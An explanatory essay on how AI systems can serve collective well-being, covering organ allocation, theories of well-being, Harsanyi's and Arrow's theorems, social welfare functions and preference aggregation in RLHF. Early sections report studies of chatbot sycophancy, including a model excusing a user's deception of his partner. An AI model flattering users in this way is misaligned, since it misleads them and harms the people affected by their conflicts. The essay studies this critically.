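# Ethical frameworks for collective well-being in AI decision-making

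## What does it mean for an AI system to serve the collective good?

The collective good is what is good for a group of people as a whole, rather than for any one member. Software now plays a part in a growing number of decisions that affect it. Transplant services use algorithms to rank patients, public agencies use them to judge who is at risk, and chatbots advise millions of people about their personal conflicts. Nearly all of these decisions help some people and disadvantage others, so anyone who builds or buys such a system needs a view on what it means to do right by the whole group. Moral philosophers and welfare economists (who study how policies affect people's lives) have debated that question since long before AI existed.

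The phrase "the collective good" specifies very little on its own. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, gives the example of the United States Constitution, whose framers twice invoked the general welfare without defining it. Economists who want to compare policies must choose a specific measure of welfare, and Manski worries that their choice often differs greatly from what the public values. A developer who writes "benefit everyone" into a specification must also define what counts as a benefit.

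### Decisions that fall on many people at once

The starkest cases involve a scarce good. In 2018 the United Kingdom began matching livers from deceased donors to adult patients nationwide, using a score. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aim is to give each liver to the patient most likely to benefit from it. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* describes the score as a prediction of how much a transplant would extend the patient's survival, based on 21 criteria about the patient and seven about the donor.

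Even "benefit" can be defined in more than one way. The British Liver Trust distinguishes giving livers to the people who will live longest after a transplant from giving them to the people who will gain the most extra life from it. Suppose a fitter patient would live fifteen years with a new liver and ten without, and a sicker one eight years with it and six months without. The fitter patient would live longer after surgery, but the sicker one would gain more life, seven and a half years rather than five. The UK scheme uses added life, and *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* lists urgency, justice and responsibility as other values that compete in the decision. Patients can find it hard to see how the score balances competing aims. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) complains that the weight of each variable is unclear and asks for peer review of the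 algorithm.

Other systems set a policy for a population. *AI in Public Decision-Making* (de Fine Licht and Folland, 2025) mentions employment agencies that use AI to estimate who is employable, police forces that use it to predict where crime will happen, and social services that use it to assess whether a child is at risk. For child protection, someone has to choose how high a predicted risk must be before an official visits the family. A low threshold identifies more children in danger but also sends officials to more parents who have done nothing wrong. The choice of threshold makes it certain that some families will be visited needlessly, although nobody picks which ones.

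The problems users bring to a chatbot often involve other people, even though it deals with one user at a time. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) recounts an exchange in which a user asked whether it had been wrong to pretend to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied that the deception seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". It reassured the user in a conversation that the girlfriend had no part in.

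The exchange comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter and agree. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot ended up about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things, than those who got a more critical one. These are stated intentions after a single conversation, and developers have since replaced the models in the study (GPT-4o was one), so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. Even so, the harm to the other person in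 the conflict is fairly clear, and a chatbot with millions of users can repeat it many times.

### What well-being consists in

To say that a system makes people better off, we need to know what well-being is. In philosophy, it means how well a person's life goes for that person. Health is surely only part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* also distinguishes it from moral goodness. Giving money to a charity may be right, and good for the people it reaches, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. A formula represents a person's well-being as a number, which is the person's welfare.

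Philosophers usually divide accounts of well-being into three kinds, as Parfit did in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists, whose view economists call preference satisfaction, hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and the development of one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them, and that others, such as being deceived or deprived of liberty, are bad for people whether or not they want to avoid them.

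A variation on one of Parfit's cases shows how the three theories of well-being differ. A woman in a care home has a son who has stopped writing to her, and an AI assistant composes affectionate letters in his name. She believes the letters are his, they delight her, and she never learns the truth. A hedonist thinks she is no worse off than if the letters were real, because her life feels the same to her. A desire theorist thinks she is worse off, because she wants her son to write to her and he doesn't. An objective-list theorist agrees that she is worse off, but on the grounds that deception and the loss of a real relationship are bad for her whatever she wants. If she cared only about getting kind letters and not about who wrote them, the desire theorist would no longer think her worse off, but the objective-list theorist still would.

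None of this refutes hedonism, because a hedonist can answer that people get more pleasure out of life if they value honest relationships for their own sake, which would explain why the case makes them uneasy.

The choice of account also affects what a public body would measure. De Fine Licht and Folland pair hedonism with an existing questionnaire about positive and negative moods, desire theories with one about satisfaction with life, and objective lists with one about purpose and growth. They suggest that an AI system that speeds up a public service might raise satisfaction while reducing people's autonomy, so scores would rise on one questionnaire and fall on another. The pairings are rough, though, because a questionnaire can only measure what people believe about their lives. The woman with the letters would report high satisfaction even though her wish has gone unfulfilled.

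### Preferences are not the same thing as well-being

A preference is a person's ranking of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists came to treat satisfied preferences as well-being partly because pleasure and pain are private and hard to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed. AI developers have relied on a similarly convenient measure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs, so that it learns to produce what they rate more highly.

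Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives three reasons why the preferences that people's behaviour reveals can mislead a system that follows them:

- People want things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience.
- They have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious.
- They adapt to their circumstances, so that someone who has had very little may have stopped wanting more.

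A housebound person who no longer asks to go out may have adapted in this way, and a system that treats her silence as contentment will not help her get out.

Counting preferences more carefully may not help. Parfit imagines an injection that gives you no pleasure but leaves you intensely wanting another dose every morning, which you can always get. If well-being were simply the sum of satisfied desires, the person who addicted you would have made you better off. Measuring an AI system's success by the number of requests it fulfilled would be the same mistake. Parfit thinks it more plausible to judge well-being by a person's preferences about their life as a whole, and most people would prefer not to be addicts.

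Another way to repair desire theories is to ask what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. This handles the case of an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he doesn't know what life outside is like. It helps less with the philosopher John Rawls's famous case of a gifted mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is best for her, while others take the case as a reason to give up desire theories.

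There is some evidence of the gap in AI systems too. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more inclined to use the model again. Stanford reports that they judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots equally objective. Training a model on these users' comparisons would push it towards flattery, so the user's preference conflicts with the interests of the person who is owed an apology. The flattery could plausibly harm the user too, if it led them to lose a friendship, but the experiments did not follow anyone for long enough to find out.

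Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, review research in which help that users value now later harms their thinking, relationships, emotional life or sense of agency. In one year-long study, cancer specialists became more productive at first, then gradually lost expertise. Denton and colleagues grant that the way developers train models is only one of several causes. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes the pattern more simply: users may prefer flattery to truth, and quick answers to understanding.

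A theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself, so it is not enough to justify an AI system overriding what people ask for. One can believe that a person is wrong about what is good for her and still think the decision is hers.

### Four choices behind every framework

An ethical framework for decisions about groups has to settle four matters, and a designer who ignores one of them settles it by default.

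The first question is whose good counts. Gabriel asks whether an AI system should consider only people now alive or also those not yet born, and only humans or also other animals that can feel. Some philosophers would add groups themselves, if a group can have a good beyond that of its members. In practice, the data often determine who counts, because people missing from the data cannot affect the score the system uses.

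The next question is what their good consists in, which the three accounts of well-being try to answer. The UK liver score predicts added survival, which is usually worth having according to all three accounts but is not the whole of a good life according to any of them.

Aggregation means combining many people's welfare, preferences or claims into one judgment. Economists often do this with a social welfare function, a formula that gives each outcome a single score. The formula might add up everyone's welfare or give extra weight to those who have least.

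The last is what may never be traded away, however much others would gain. Gabriel describes rights as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that "resist aggregation". For example, a society may not scapegoat an innocent person, even to prevent violence. Manski describes a two-stage procedure, favoured by many philosophers, in which society first excludes the policies that violate a principle and then compares the consequences of the rest. He complains that these philosophers rarely explain what to do when two principles conflict.

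*A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin, 2025) illustrates how a designer might write down such a limit. Lin would allocate livers to maximise the expected benefit of transplants, but would forbid passing over a patient at high risk of dying soon when the gain to someone else is marginal or uncertain. This is weaker than a right, since a large and well-supported gain could still override it.

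People who agree on what well-being is can still disagree about how to distribute it and whether any rights are absolute. For example, a hedonist may want to maximize total pleasure or to help the most miserable first, and may or may not accept absolute rights.

### Three families of theory

Theories of aggregate welfare judge an option by combining everyone's resulting well-being into one score. The best known is utilitarianism, which holds that the right choice is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting each person's equally. Related views also use a single score but count gains to different people differently.

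The capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, starts from what people are able to do and be. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as staying at home or being well nourished. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. Someone who stays at home because she likes it and someone who stays at home because she cannot get down the stairs share a functioning, but only the first has the capability to go out.

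Social contract theorists look for principles that the people affected would accept, or could not reasonably reject, under fair conditions. In Rawls's version, people choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position in society they will occupy. Gabriel applies a similar idea to AI. Because people disagree about morality and will continue to, he thinks the task is to find principles they could regard as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into AI systems.

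### The three timetables

These theories can be compared using one invented case. A care service uses an AI scheduler to plan home visits for three residents. The service has too few carers to give everyone the visits that would suit them best, and the scheduler has found three timetables the staff could carry out. The numbers are each resident's welfare under each timetable.

| | First resident | Second resident | Third resident |
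|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable A | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Timetable B | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Timetable C | 7 | 6 | 5 |

A higher number means the resident's life goes better. In this example, the scale is the same for all three residents, so a rise from 4 to 5 is as large an improvement for one as for another. Real services have no such scale, and people often dispute judgements about how one person's gain compares with another's, which economists call interpersonal comparisons.

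The table does not show that the third resident needs a carer's help to leave home. She can go out under Timetables B and C, but not under Timetable A, where no visit is long enough for that. Her welfare of 1 may partly reflect this, but a resident who could go out whenever she liked and was in constant pain might also score 1. A scheduler that received only the nine numbers could not tell the two residents apart.

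## Why would an AI maximise total well-being, and how are gains and losses added up?

The simplest way for a scheduler to use the nine numbers is to add up each row. Timetable A totals 21, B 20 and C 18, so a scheduler that maximises the utilitarian sum chooses A. Under A, the first two residents each get two more points than under B and the third gets three fewer, so the combined gain of four outweighs the loss of three.

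The usual reason for adding is impartiality, the idea that a point of welfare should count the same whoever gets it. But impartiality alone doesn't require adding. Favouring a resident because of who she is would be partial, but favouring her because she is badly off need not be. Multiplying the three numbers, or looking only at the lowest one, is just as impartial as adding them, since swapping two residents' numbers changes neither result. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the classical utilitarians Mill and Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted.

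### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi supplied the missing argument in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns prospects, which are options with uncertain results. Most of a scheduler's options are like this, since a carer may fall ill or a resident may get worse. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) describe the aim of this line of work as collective decisions that are both rational and democratic. For a fixed group of people, Harsanyi assumed that:

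- each person's ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty;
- society's ranking obeys it too;
- if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society.

Expected utility theory has four axioms for ranking prospects. The ranking must cover every pair of prospects, and it must be transitive, so that if one prospect beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. No outcome may be so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it settles every choice. Finally, the independence axiom says that if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both must not reverse their order. Anyone whose ranking meets these conditions ranks prospects as if she had given every outcome a number, its utility, and preferred the prospect with the higher probability-weighted average utility.

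A person's utilities can be measured by how they compare outcomes with gambles. Suppose Ann finds an ordinary week as good as a 60% chance of her best possible week and a 40% chance of her worst. If her worst week has utility 0 and her best has utility 1, an ordinary week has utility 0.6. Suppose Bob's ordinary week has utility 0.5 on his own scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how a weighted sum of utilities follows, using fruit instead of weeks. Let x be the value to society of both having an ordinary week, on a scale where 0 means both have their worst week and 1 means both have their best.

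1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, either both get an ordinary week or both get their worst. In the other, one gets an ordinary week and the other gets their worst, and the coin decides who. Ann has a 50% chance of an ordinary week in either case, and so does Bob. Both are indifferent, so society must be as well.
2. Now consider the outcome in which Ann has an ordinary week and Bob has his worst. Ann finds this as good as a 60% chance of her best week, and Bob has his worst week regardless. Society must therefore value it at 0.6w, where w is the value to society of Ann's best week combined with Bob's worst.
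3. By the same reasoning, an ordinary week for Bob combined with Ann's worst is worth 0.5v, where v is the value to society of Bob's best week combined with Ann's worst.
4. Society values a gamble at its average. The first coin toss is worth half of x, and the second is worth half of 0.6w plus half of 0.5v. The two tosses are equally good, so x = 0.6w + 0.5v.

The value to society is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities, with weights w and v, and the same reasoning extends to any number of people. We add the utilities because the premises let us replace an outcome in which both people get something with a gamble in which one or the other does, and we calculate a gamble's value by adding the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

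*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to AI and argues that an AI that combines people's preferences in any way other than adding up their utilities may make a choice that is bad for every one of them. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.) For example, a scheduler can give Ann and Bob a utility of 4 each for certain, or it can toss a coin and give one of them 9 and the other 1. Each expects 5 from the coin toss, so both prefer it. A scheduler that ranks outcomes by the lowest utility chooses the certain option, because it values that option at 4 and the toss at 1. A scheduler that multiplies the utilities also chooses the certain option, since 9 × 1 is less than 4 × 4. A scheduler that adds them chooses the toss, since 9 + 1 is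 more than 4 + 4.

Philosophers disagree about whether overruling them would be a mistake. However the coin lands, one of them is certain to end up at 1. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that a planner should decide as it would with full information. With that information, the scheduler would be choosing between giving them 9 and 1 or 4 each, and it might well choose the equal outcome. People can also agree for bad reasons. Ann and Bob might both welcome a gamble because each is certain of winning it, and they can't both be right. Some economists therefore hold that a planner should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs.

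### What the theorem's numbers measure

Harsanyi's premises do not fix the weights, so Ann's could be ten times Bob's. If the premises require only that two prospects be equally good overall when they are equally good for everyone, a weight can even be zero or negative. A stronger premise makes every weight positive: if a prospect is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better overall. To make the weights equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, according to which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. That principle only makes sense if we can compare Ann's level of well-being with Bob's.

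Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a more basic objection. The theorem's utilities, which come from preferences between gambles, rank outcomes correctly for each person, but differences in utility need not match differences in that person's well-being. Suppose the numbers in the three timetables measure well-being, and everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Total utility is then 7.32 for Timetable A, 7.66 for B and 7.33 for C. A scheduler that maximises this total satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises and chooses B, even though A has the most well-being.

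Harsanyi rejected Sen's objection and accused him of a "camouflage operation", accepting the utilitarian's formula while refusing to call it utilitarian. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks that Harsanyi misunderstood Sen's point, but that the point had less substance than Sen supposed. When we sort cube-shaped packages by size, we can easily tell which of two is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Greaves argues that the meaning of "twice as well off" was unsettled in the same way before decision theory existed, so Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to settle it.

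This is less helpful to a designer whose welfare numbers come from another source. If a scheduler uses scores from a health questionnaire, the questionnaire already determines the size of the gaps between scores. Whether those gaps match people's attitudes to gambles is an empirical question.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that Sen is right about the theorem on its own, but they point out that it still links attitudes to risk within a life with attitudes to inequality between lives. If utility rises in proportion to well-being, adding up well-being is correct, and tossing a coin for double or nothing with her well-being is just as good for a person as keeping what she has. If extra well-being adds less and less utility, caution is better for each person, and gains to the worse off matter more to society. Someone who accepts the premises can't recommend caution within each life while ignoring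 inequality between lives.

Completing the case for the sum requires showing that neutrality about risk is correct. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that neutrality looks implausible at first. They suggest that, since the theorem and impartiality together require the same attitude to risk for everybody, neutrality has the advantage of being symmetrical between caution and recklessness. That seems a weak reason to tell a patient that staking all her future well-being on a coin toss would be no worse for her than keeping it.

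### Fair chances

Diamond (1967) argued against Harsanyi's premise that society should obey expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate his objection with one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the doctor should draw lots. But if it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, then under expected utility theory a lottery between them is only as good as giving it to the first patient. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* traces the conflict to the independence axiom and finds that it arises even under very weak notions of a fair chance.

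The philosopher John Broome replies that the outcomes should be described more fully. Losing a fair draw is a different outcome from being passed over without one, and the second may involve an extra harm, which can be included in the sum like any other. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that outcomes need careful description, but they doubt that this solves the problem, because someone still has to say how to redescribe them, and it isn't clear that this can always be done without contradiction.

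Their own solution is to treat chances as things that people can value in themselves. A half chance of a kidney might then be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney, so two half chances would add up to more than one certainty. A planner who adds up what the prospects are worth to each patient would then draw lots. The drawback is that this planner still adds but has given up the theory of choice from which Harsanyi derived the adding.

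An AI that maximises total well-being can at least break ties by lottery, since a lottery doesn't lower the total. This matters because software often breaks ties by the order in which records are stored. If two residents have equal claims to the last visit of the day, a scheduler that works this way will give it to the same one every time.

### Arrow's theorem

All of this assumes that the scheduler has numbers. Often people provide only a ranking, such as which of two timetables they would rather have. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could turn individual rankings into a ranking for society while meeting four modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists them:

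- Unrestricted domain: the method must handle any coherent rankings that people might have.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, society must too.
- Non-dictatorship: there must be no individual whose strict preferences society always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that, except in the simplest cases, no method meets all four conditions. Majority voting works well with two options but can fail with three. For example, suppose three residents are choosing between a morning, an afternoon and an evening outing. The first ranks them morning, afternoon, evening. The second ranks them afternoon, evening, morning, and the third evening, morning, afternoon. Two of the three prefer morning to afternoon, two prefer afternoon to evening, and two prefer evening to morning,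 so majority voting produces no consistent ranking. Giving points for first, second and third place always produces a ranking, but the group's order between morning and afternoon can then depend on where people place the evening, which breaks the independence condition.

A ranking of the three timetables omits how well off each one would leave a resident. The first two residents rank them A, B, C, and the third ranks them C, B, A. Her welfare under A, B and C is 1, 4 and 5, but her ranking would be the same if those figures were 8, 9 and 10. Timetable A leaves her in misery in the first case and slightly disappointed in the second, yet any method that uses only rankings must treat the two cases alike.

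Sen argued that we can escape Arrow's impossibility result by using more information about welfare. If we know how well off each person would be on a common scale, then the sum, the product and maximin all meet natural counterparts of Arrow's conditions. Knowing how strongly each person feels on a private scale isn't enough, because the impossibility returns unless we can compare the scales. Ng reported in 1982 that researchers in the field increasingly saw such comparisons as unavoidable for any reasonable social choice. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames Arrow's independence condition on logical positivism, the doctrine that a statement about the world is meaningless unless observation could test it, and thinks that economists never needed to read the theorem as a paradox. The theorem doesn't show that an AI system cannot combine people's interests, but it does show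 that a developer who collects only rankings will have too little information to do so.

### From the sum to the worst off

Even with comparable numbers, a designer has to decide how much more a gain matters when it goes to someone badly off. One formula covers a whole range of answers:

W = Σ u^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here u is a person's welfare, which must be above zero, Σ means adding over everyone affected, and γ (gamma) sets how much priority the worse off get. When γ is 0, W is the utilitarian sum. When γ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so W becomes the sum of the logarithms of u. This ranks options in the same way as multiplying everyone's welfare together, which gives the Nash product. As γ grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin, with ties going to the option that is better for the next worst off.

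A small gain to a person at welfare level u increases W in proportion to u^(−γ). If γ is 1, a small gain to the third resident under Timetable A, whose welfare is 1, counts ten times as much as the same gain to either of the others, whose welfare is 10. If γ is 2, it counts a hundred times as much.

| Rule | Timetable A | Timetable B | Timetable C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (γ = 0) | 21 | 20 | 18 | A |
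| Product (γ = 1) | 100 | 256 | 210 | B |
| Lowest welfare (γ → ∞) | 1 | 4 | 5 | C |

Given the same facts, each of the three rules leads to a different timetable. But the designer does not need an exact value of γ. Timetable A ranks first only when γ is below about 0.2, and C only when it is above about 2.4, so people who disagree widely about priority could still agree on B.

In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) set out the axioms behind this family. The score must rise if everyone becomes better off, and it must not depend on people's names. People whose welfare is the same under two options must not affect which option ranks higher. Multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number must not change the ranking. Together with a technical condition that rules out sudden jumps, these axioms leave only this formula, but γ can still be negative, which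 would favour the better off. Adding the Pigou–Dalton principle excludes negative values. Under this principle, moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, is an improvement. The sum also fails this test, because such a transfer leaves the total unchanged.

Heidari and colleagues use the formula to train prediction models. Their method minimises a model's prediction error while keeping the average score of the people assessed above a chosen threshold. In their experiments, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold or gave more priority to people with low benefits. Raising the threshold also narrowed the gaps between social groups in false positive and false negative rates, and often made individual outcomes less unequal.

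However, the input to their formula is a benefit such as a predicted salary, rather than well-being itself. An extra £1,000 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a utilitarian will usually give it to the poor person because that adds more to total well-being. Prioritarianism also gives extra weight to the well-being itself when the recipient is badly off. If a designer takes a value of γ meant for income and applies it to welfare scores that already allow for the diminishing value of money, the designer will count that diminishing value twice.

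### Comparing one person's gain with another's

The timetable example assumes that all three residents' welfare numbers are on one scale. Suppose instead that the third resident's numbers should all be ten times larger, perhaps because her questionnaire used different units. Her numbers would then be 10, 40 and 50.

| Rule | Timetable A | Timetable B | Timetable C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
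| Sum | 30 | 56 | 63 | C |
| Product | 1,000 | 2,560 | 2,100 | B |
| Lowest welfare | 10 | 8 | 6 | A |

The sum and maximin now each select the option the other selected before, although nothing in anyone's life has changed. The product's ranking stays the same because every option's score is ten times what it was, though that ranking does depend on where each scale has its zero. A much smaller error would be enough to affect the sum. If one of the third resident's points is really worth a third more than one of the others', A and B tie. Above that, B has the highest sum, until her points are worth more than three times the others' and C overtakes it.

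Different rules require different comparisons of well-being between people. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, separate comparisons of levels (is she worse off than he is?) from comparisons of differences (would she gain more than he would lose?). Maximin requires only comparisons of levels, and the sum requires only comparisons of differences.

Economists have tried to do without such comparisons. Manski recounts how in the 1930s and 1940s they retreated to asking whether a change would benefit someone and harm nobody. That test can't choose between the timetables, because every switch between them makes at least one resident worse off. A later method, common in cost-benefit analysis, adds up how much money people would pay for a change. But rich people can pay more, so this method gives more weight to what they want. Manski discusses an example in which such an analysis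 would recommend moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one.

Another proposal is to rescale everyone's numbers so that each person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, and then add. For the timetables this gives A a total of 2, B about 1.58 and C 1, whatever units the third resident's questionnaire used. But the result can change if a fourth timetable is added that leaves the first two residents at 0 and the third at 5. Nobody would choose it, since C is better for two residents and as good for the third, but it stretches the first two residents' scales and so shrinks the differences between A, B and C on them. The totals become 2 for A, 2.35 for B and 2.3 for C, and the choice switches from A to B. Rescaling also gives the same range to someone who barely minds which timetable she gets and someone whose health depends on it.

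Adler and Decancq start from cases where comparing people's well-being seems easy. If two people have the same income, health and other circumstances, and the same preferences, then surely they are equally well off. Changes in well-being can be compared too. Suppose we can say that one change would do more for Stacey than a second change would, and that Thom's situation before and after the second change would be just like hers. Then the first change would do more for Stacey than the second would for Thom.

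People with different preferences are harder to compare. One approach translates each person's situation into a common form that she finds equally good. Someone with £20,000 a year and bad arthritis might find her situation as good as having £12,000 a year in full health. The £12,000 is her equivalent income, which can be compared with other people's. A second approach, which Harsanyi took, uses each person's attitudes to gambles. Adler and Decancq would first "launder" the preferences by correcting them for misinformation and inconsistency, which requires someone to decide what counts as a correction.

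The size of a gain is hard to measure. Health economists sometimes ask how many people would need to get a small improvement for it to be worth as much as a large improvement for one person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk object that this method already assumes we should add gains across people, so it can't support doing so. Economists could instead ask how many years in one state are worth a year in a better one. That avoids adding across people, but it assumes that well-being adds up over time, so that the eightieth year of a life is worth as much as the thirtieth. A hedonist might count the smallest changes in pleasure that a person can notice. More sensitive people would then gain more from the same rise in income, and a being whose gains were large enough could claim all the resources, a problem philosophers call the utility monster.

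Bradley and Stefánsson see no obstacle in principle to comparing people, because how good a prospect is for someone depends on measurable facts about the prospect and the person, though measuring them may be difficult in practice. Harsanyi argued that anyone who is impartial and accepts his premises must act as if they were making such comparisons, whether or not they have enough facts to justify them. A scheduler that leaves the questionnaire scores unadjusted isn't neutral, because it treats a point as worth the same for everyone. The designer can at least work out how large an error in the scales would change the choice. The timetables show that a worryingly small error may be enough when the scheduler maximises the sum.

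### Priority and equality

Prioritarians and egalitarians both tend to help the worst off first, but for different reasons. A prioritarian cares about how badly off the third resident is in absolute terms, while an egalitarian thinks it is bad in itself that she has less than the others. They disagree when we can reduce a gap only by making the better-off worse off.

Suppose a scheduler took Timetable A and cancelled enough of the first two residents' visits to lower their welfare to 1, the same as the third resident's, without giving the third any of those visits. Everyone would then be equal, but no one would be better off. If equality is good in itself, this outcome would seem to be better in at least one respect, which critics find hard to believe. This is the levelling-down objection. The formula avoids it for every finite value of γ, because W falls whenever some people lose and nobody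 gains. Under simple maximin, the two outcomes are equally good because only the lowest welfare level counts.

Heidari and colleagues give a similar example from machine learning. One model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8. Another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A designer who minimises inequality will choose the first model, although four people would gain at least 0.1 under the second and the fifth would lose only 0.02. In a pure case of levelling down, nobody would do worse under the second model. Maximin also favours the first model, but the formula favours it only if γ is above about 65. Levelling down is a real risk because most of the definitions of algorithmic fairness that Heidari and colleagues surveyed in 2018 aim at some kind of equality, and a developer can often satisfy such a definition by making a system worse for the group it serves best.

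Egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several. They can regret the gap between the residents and still refuse to cancel anyone's visits, because the loss of well-being matters far more. A critic may insist that an outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for someone, but many people already reject that principle in other cases. For instance, they think it bad if a cruel person prospers, even when his prosperity harms nobody. Egalitarians can also point out that inequality often harms people. If the third resident feels humiliated because the service treats her as an afterthought, narrowing the gap may raise her welfare, in which case it isn't pure levelling down.

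Prioritarianism avoids the objection but has trouble with risk. Unless she makes an exception for risks that everyone accepts, a prioritarian who applies the formula to final outcomes will refuse some gambles that everyone affected wants, including Ann and Bob's coin toss if her γ is above 0.5. Prioritarianism also ignores complaints that depend on comparison. Under the formula, the third resident, at welfare 4, has an equally strong claim to an extra visit whether her neighbours are at 8 or at 4, while an egalitarian thinks her neighbours' position makes a difference. Ignoring comparisons does make scheduling simpler, because a scheduler can settle a choice that affects two residents without checking how everyone else is doing.

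Applying either view also requires identifying who is worst off. Adler and Decancq note that the numbers in a social welfare function should in principle describe whole lifetimes. A care timetable covers only a week or so. The third resident might have the lowest welfare this week even though the service gave her more than anyone else for months, or even though she has had a long and fortunate life. A scheduler that uses only this week's numbers may therefore give priority to the wrong person.

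## What happens to minorities when a model is trained on everyone's preferences?

Training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) aggregates many people's choices, even though developers don't usually write down a social welfare function. This aggregation leaves some people worse off.

### How many people's choices become one reward

RLHF usually has three steps:

1. Each participant sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer.
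2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that someone picks A over B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

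The formula in step 2 suits one person who sometimes makes mistakes, or many people judging the same fact. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) objects that people who compare a chatbot's answers may disagree because their values differ, in which case there is no common truth for the scores to approximate. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) says that the developer in effect constructs a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everybody's choices. Researchers designed the method for a single representative user, but it becomes a voting rule that nobody chose for that purpose when people with different values supply the choices.

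Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. Sixty slightly prefer A, which would leave each of them 1 unit of welfare better off than B would. Forty strongly prefer B, which would leave each of them 5 units better off than A would. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40. The formula gives 60% when d is ln 1.5, so the best-fitting lead for A is about 0.41. But B is better for total welfare, because the forty would gain 200 units from it and the sixty would lose only 60. A's lead would still be 0.41 if the forty cared a hundred times as much, because a label records which answer someone prefers and not how strongly. If the penalty in step 3 is weak, even this small lead is enough for the model to give answer A nearly every time.

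The forty do better if people make mistakes. Suppose each person chooses as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with their own gain as d. The sixty then pick A only 73% of the time, while the forty pick B more than 99% of the time, so B gets about 56% of the labels and the higher score. The labels contain some information about strength of preference because people make mistakes more often when they care less. More careful labelling removes this information. If every gain had 1.6 times as much influence on people's choices, A and B would tie, and with any more influence A would win again.

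### When the reward model overrules everyone

Ge and colleagues tested reward learning against two conditions. Arrow's Pareto condition requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, then it does. They assumed a linear reward model, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of its measurable features. Under that assumption, standard reward learning can violate both conditions, as can any method that minimises a convex penalty of the usual kind, one that rises at least in proportion to the gap in scores when a pair is ranked wrongly.

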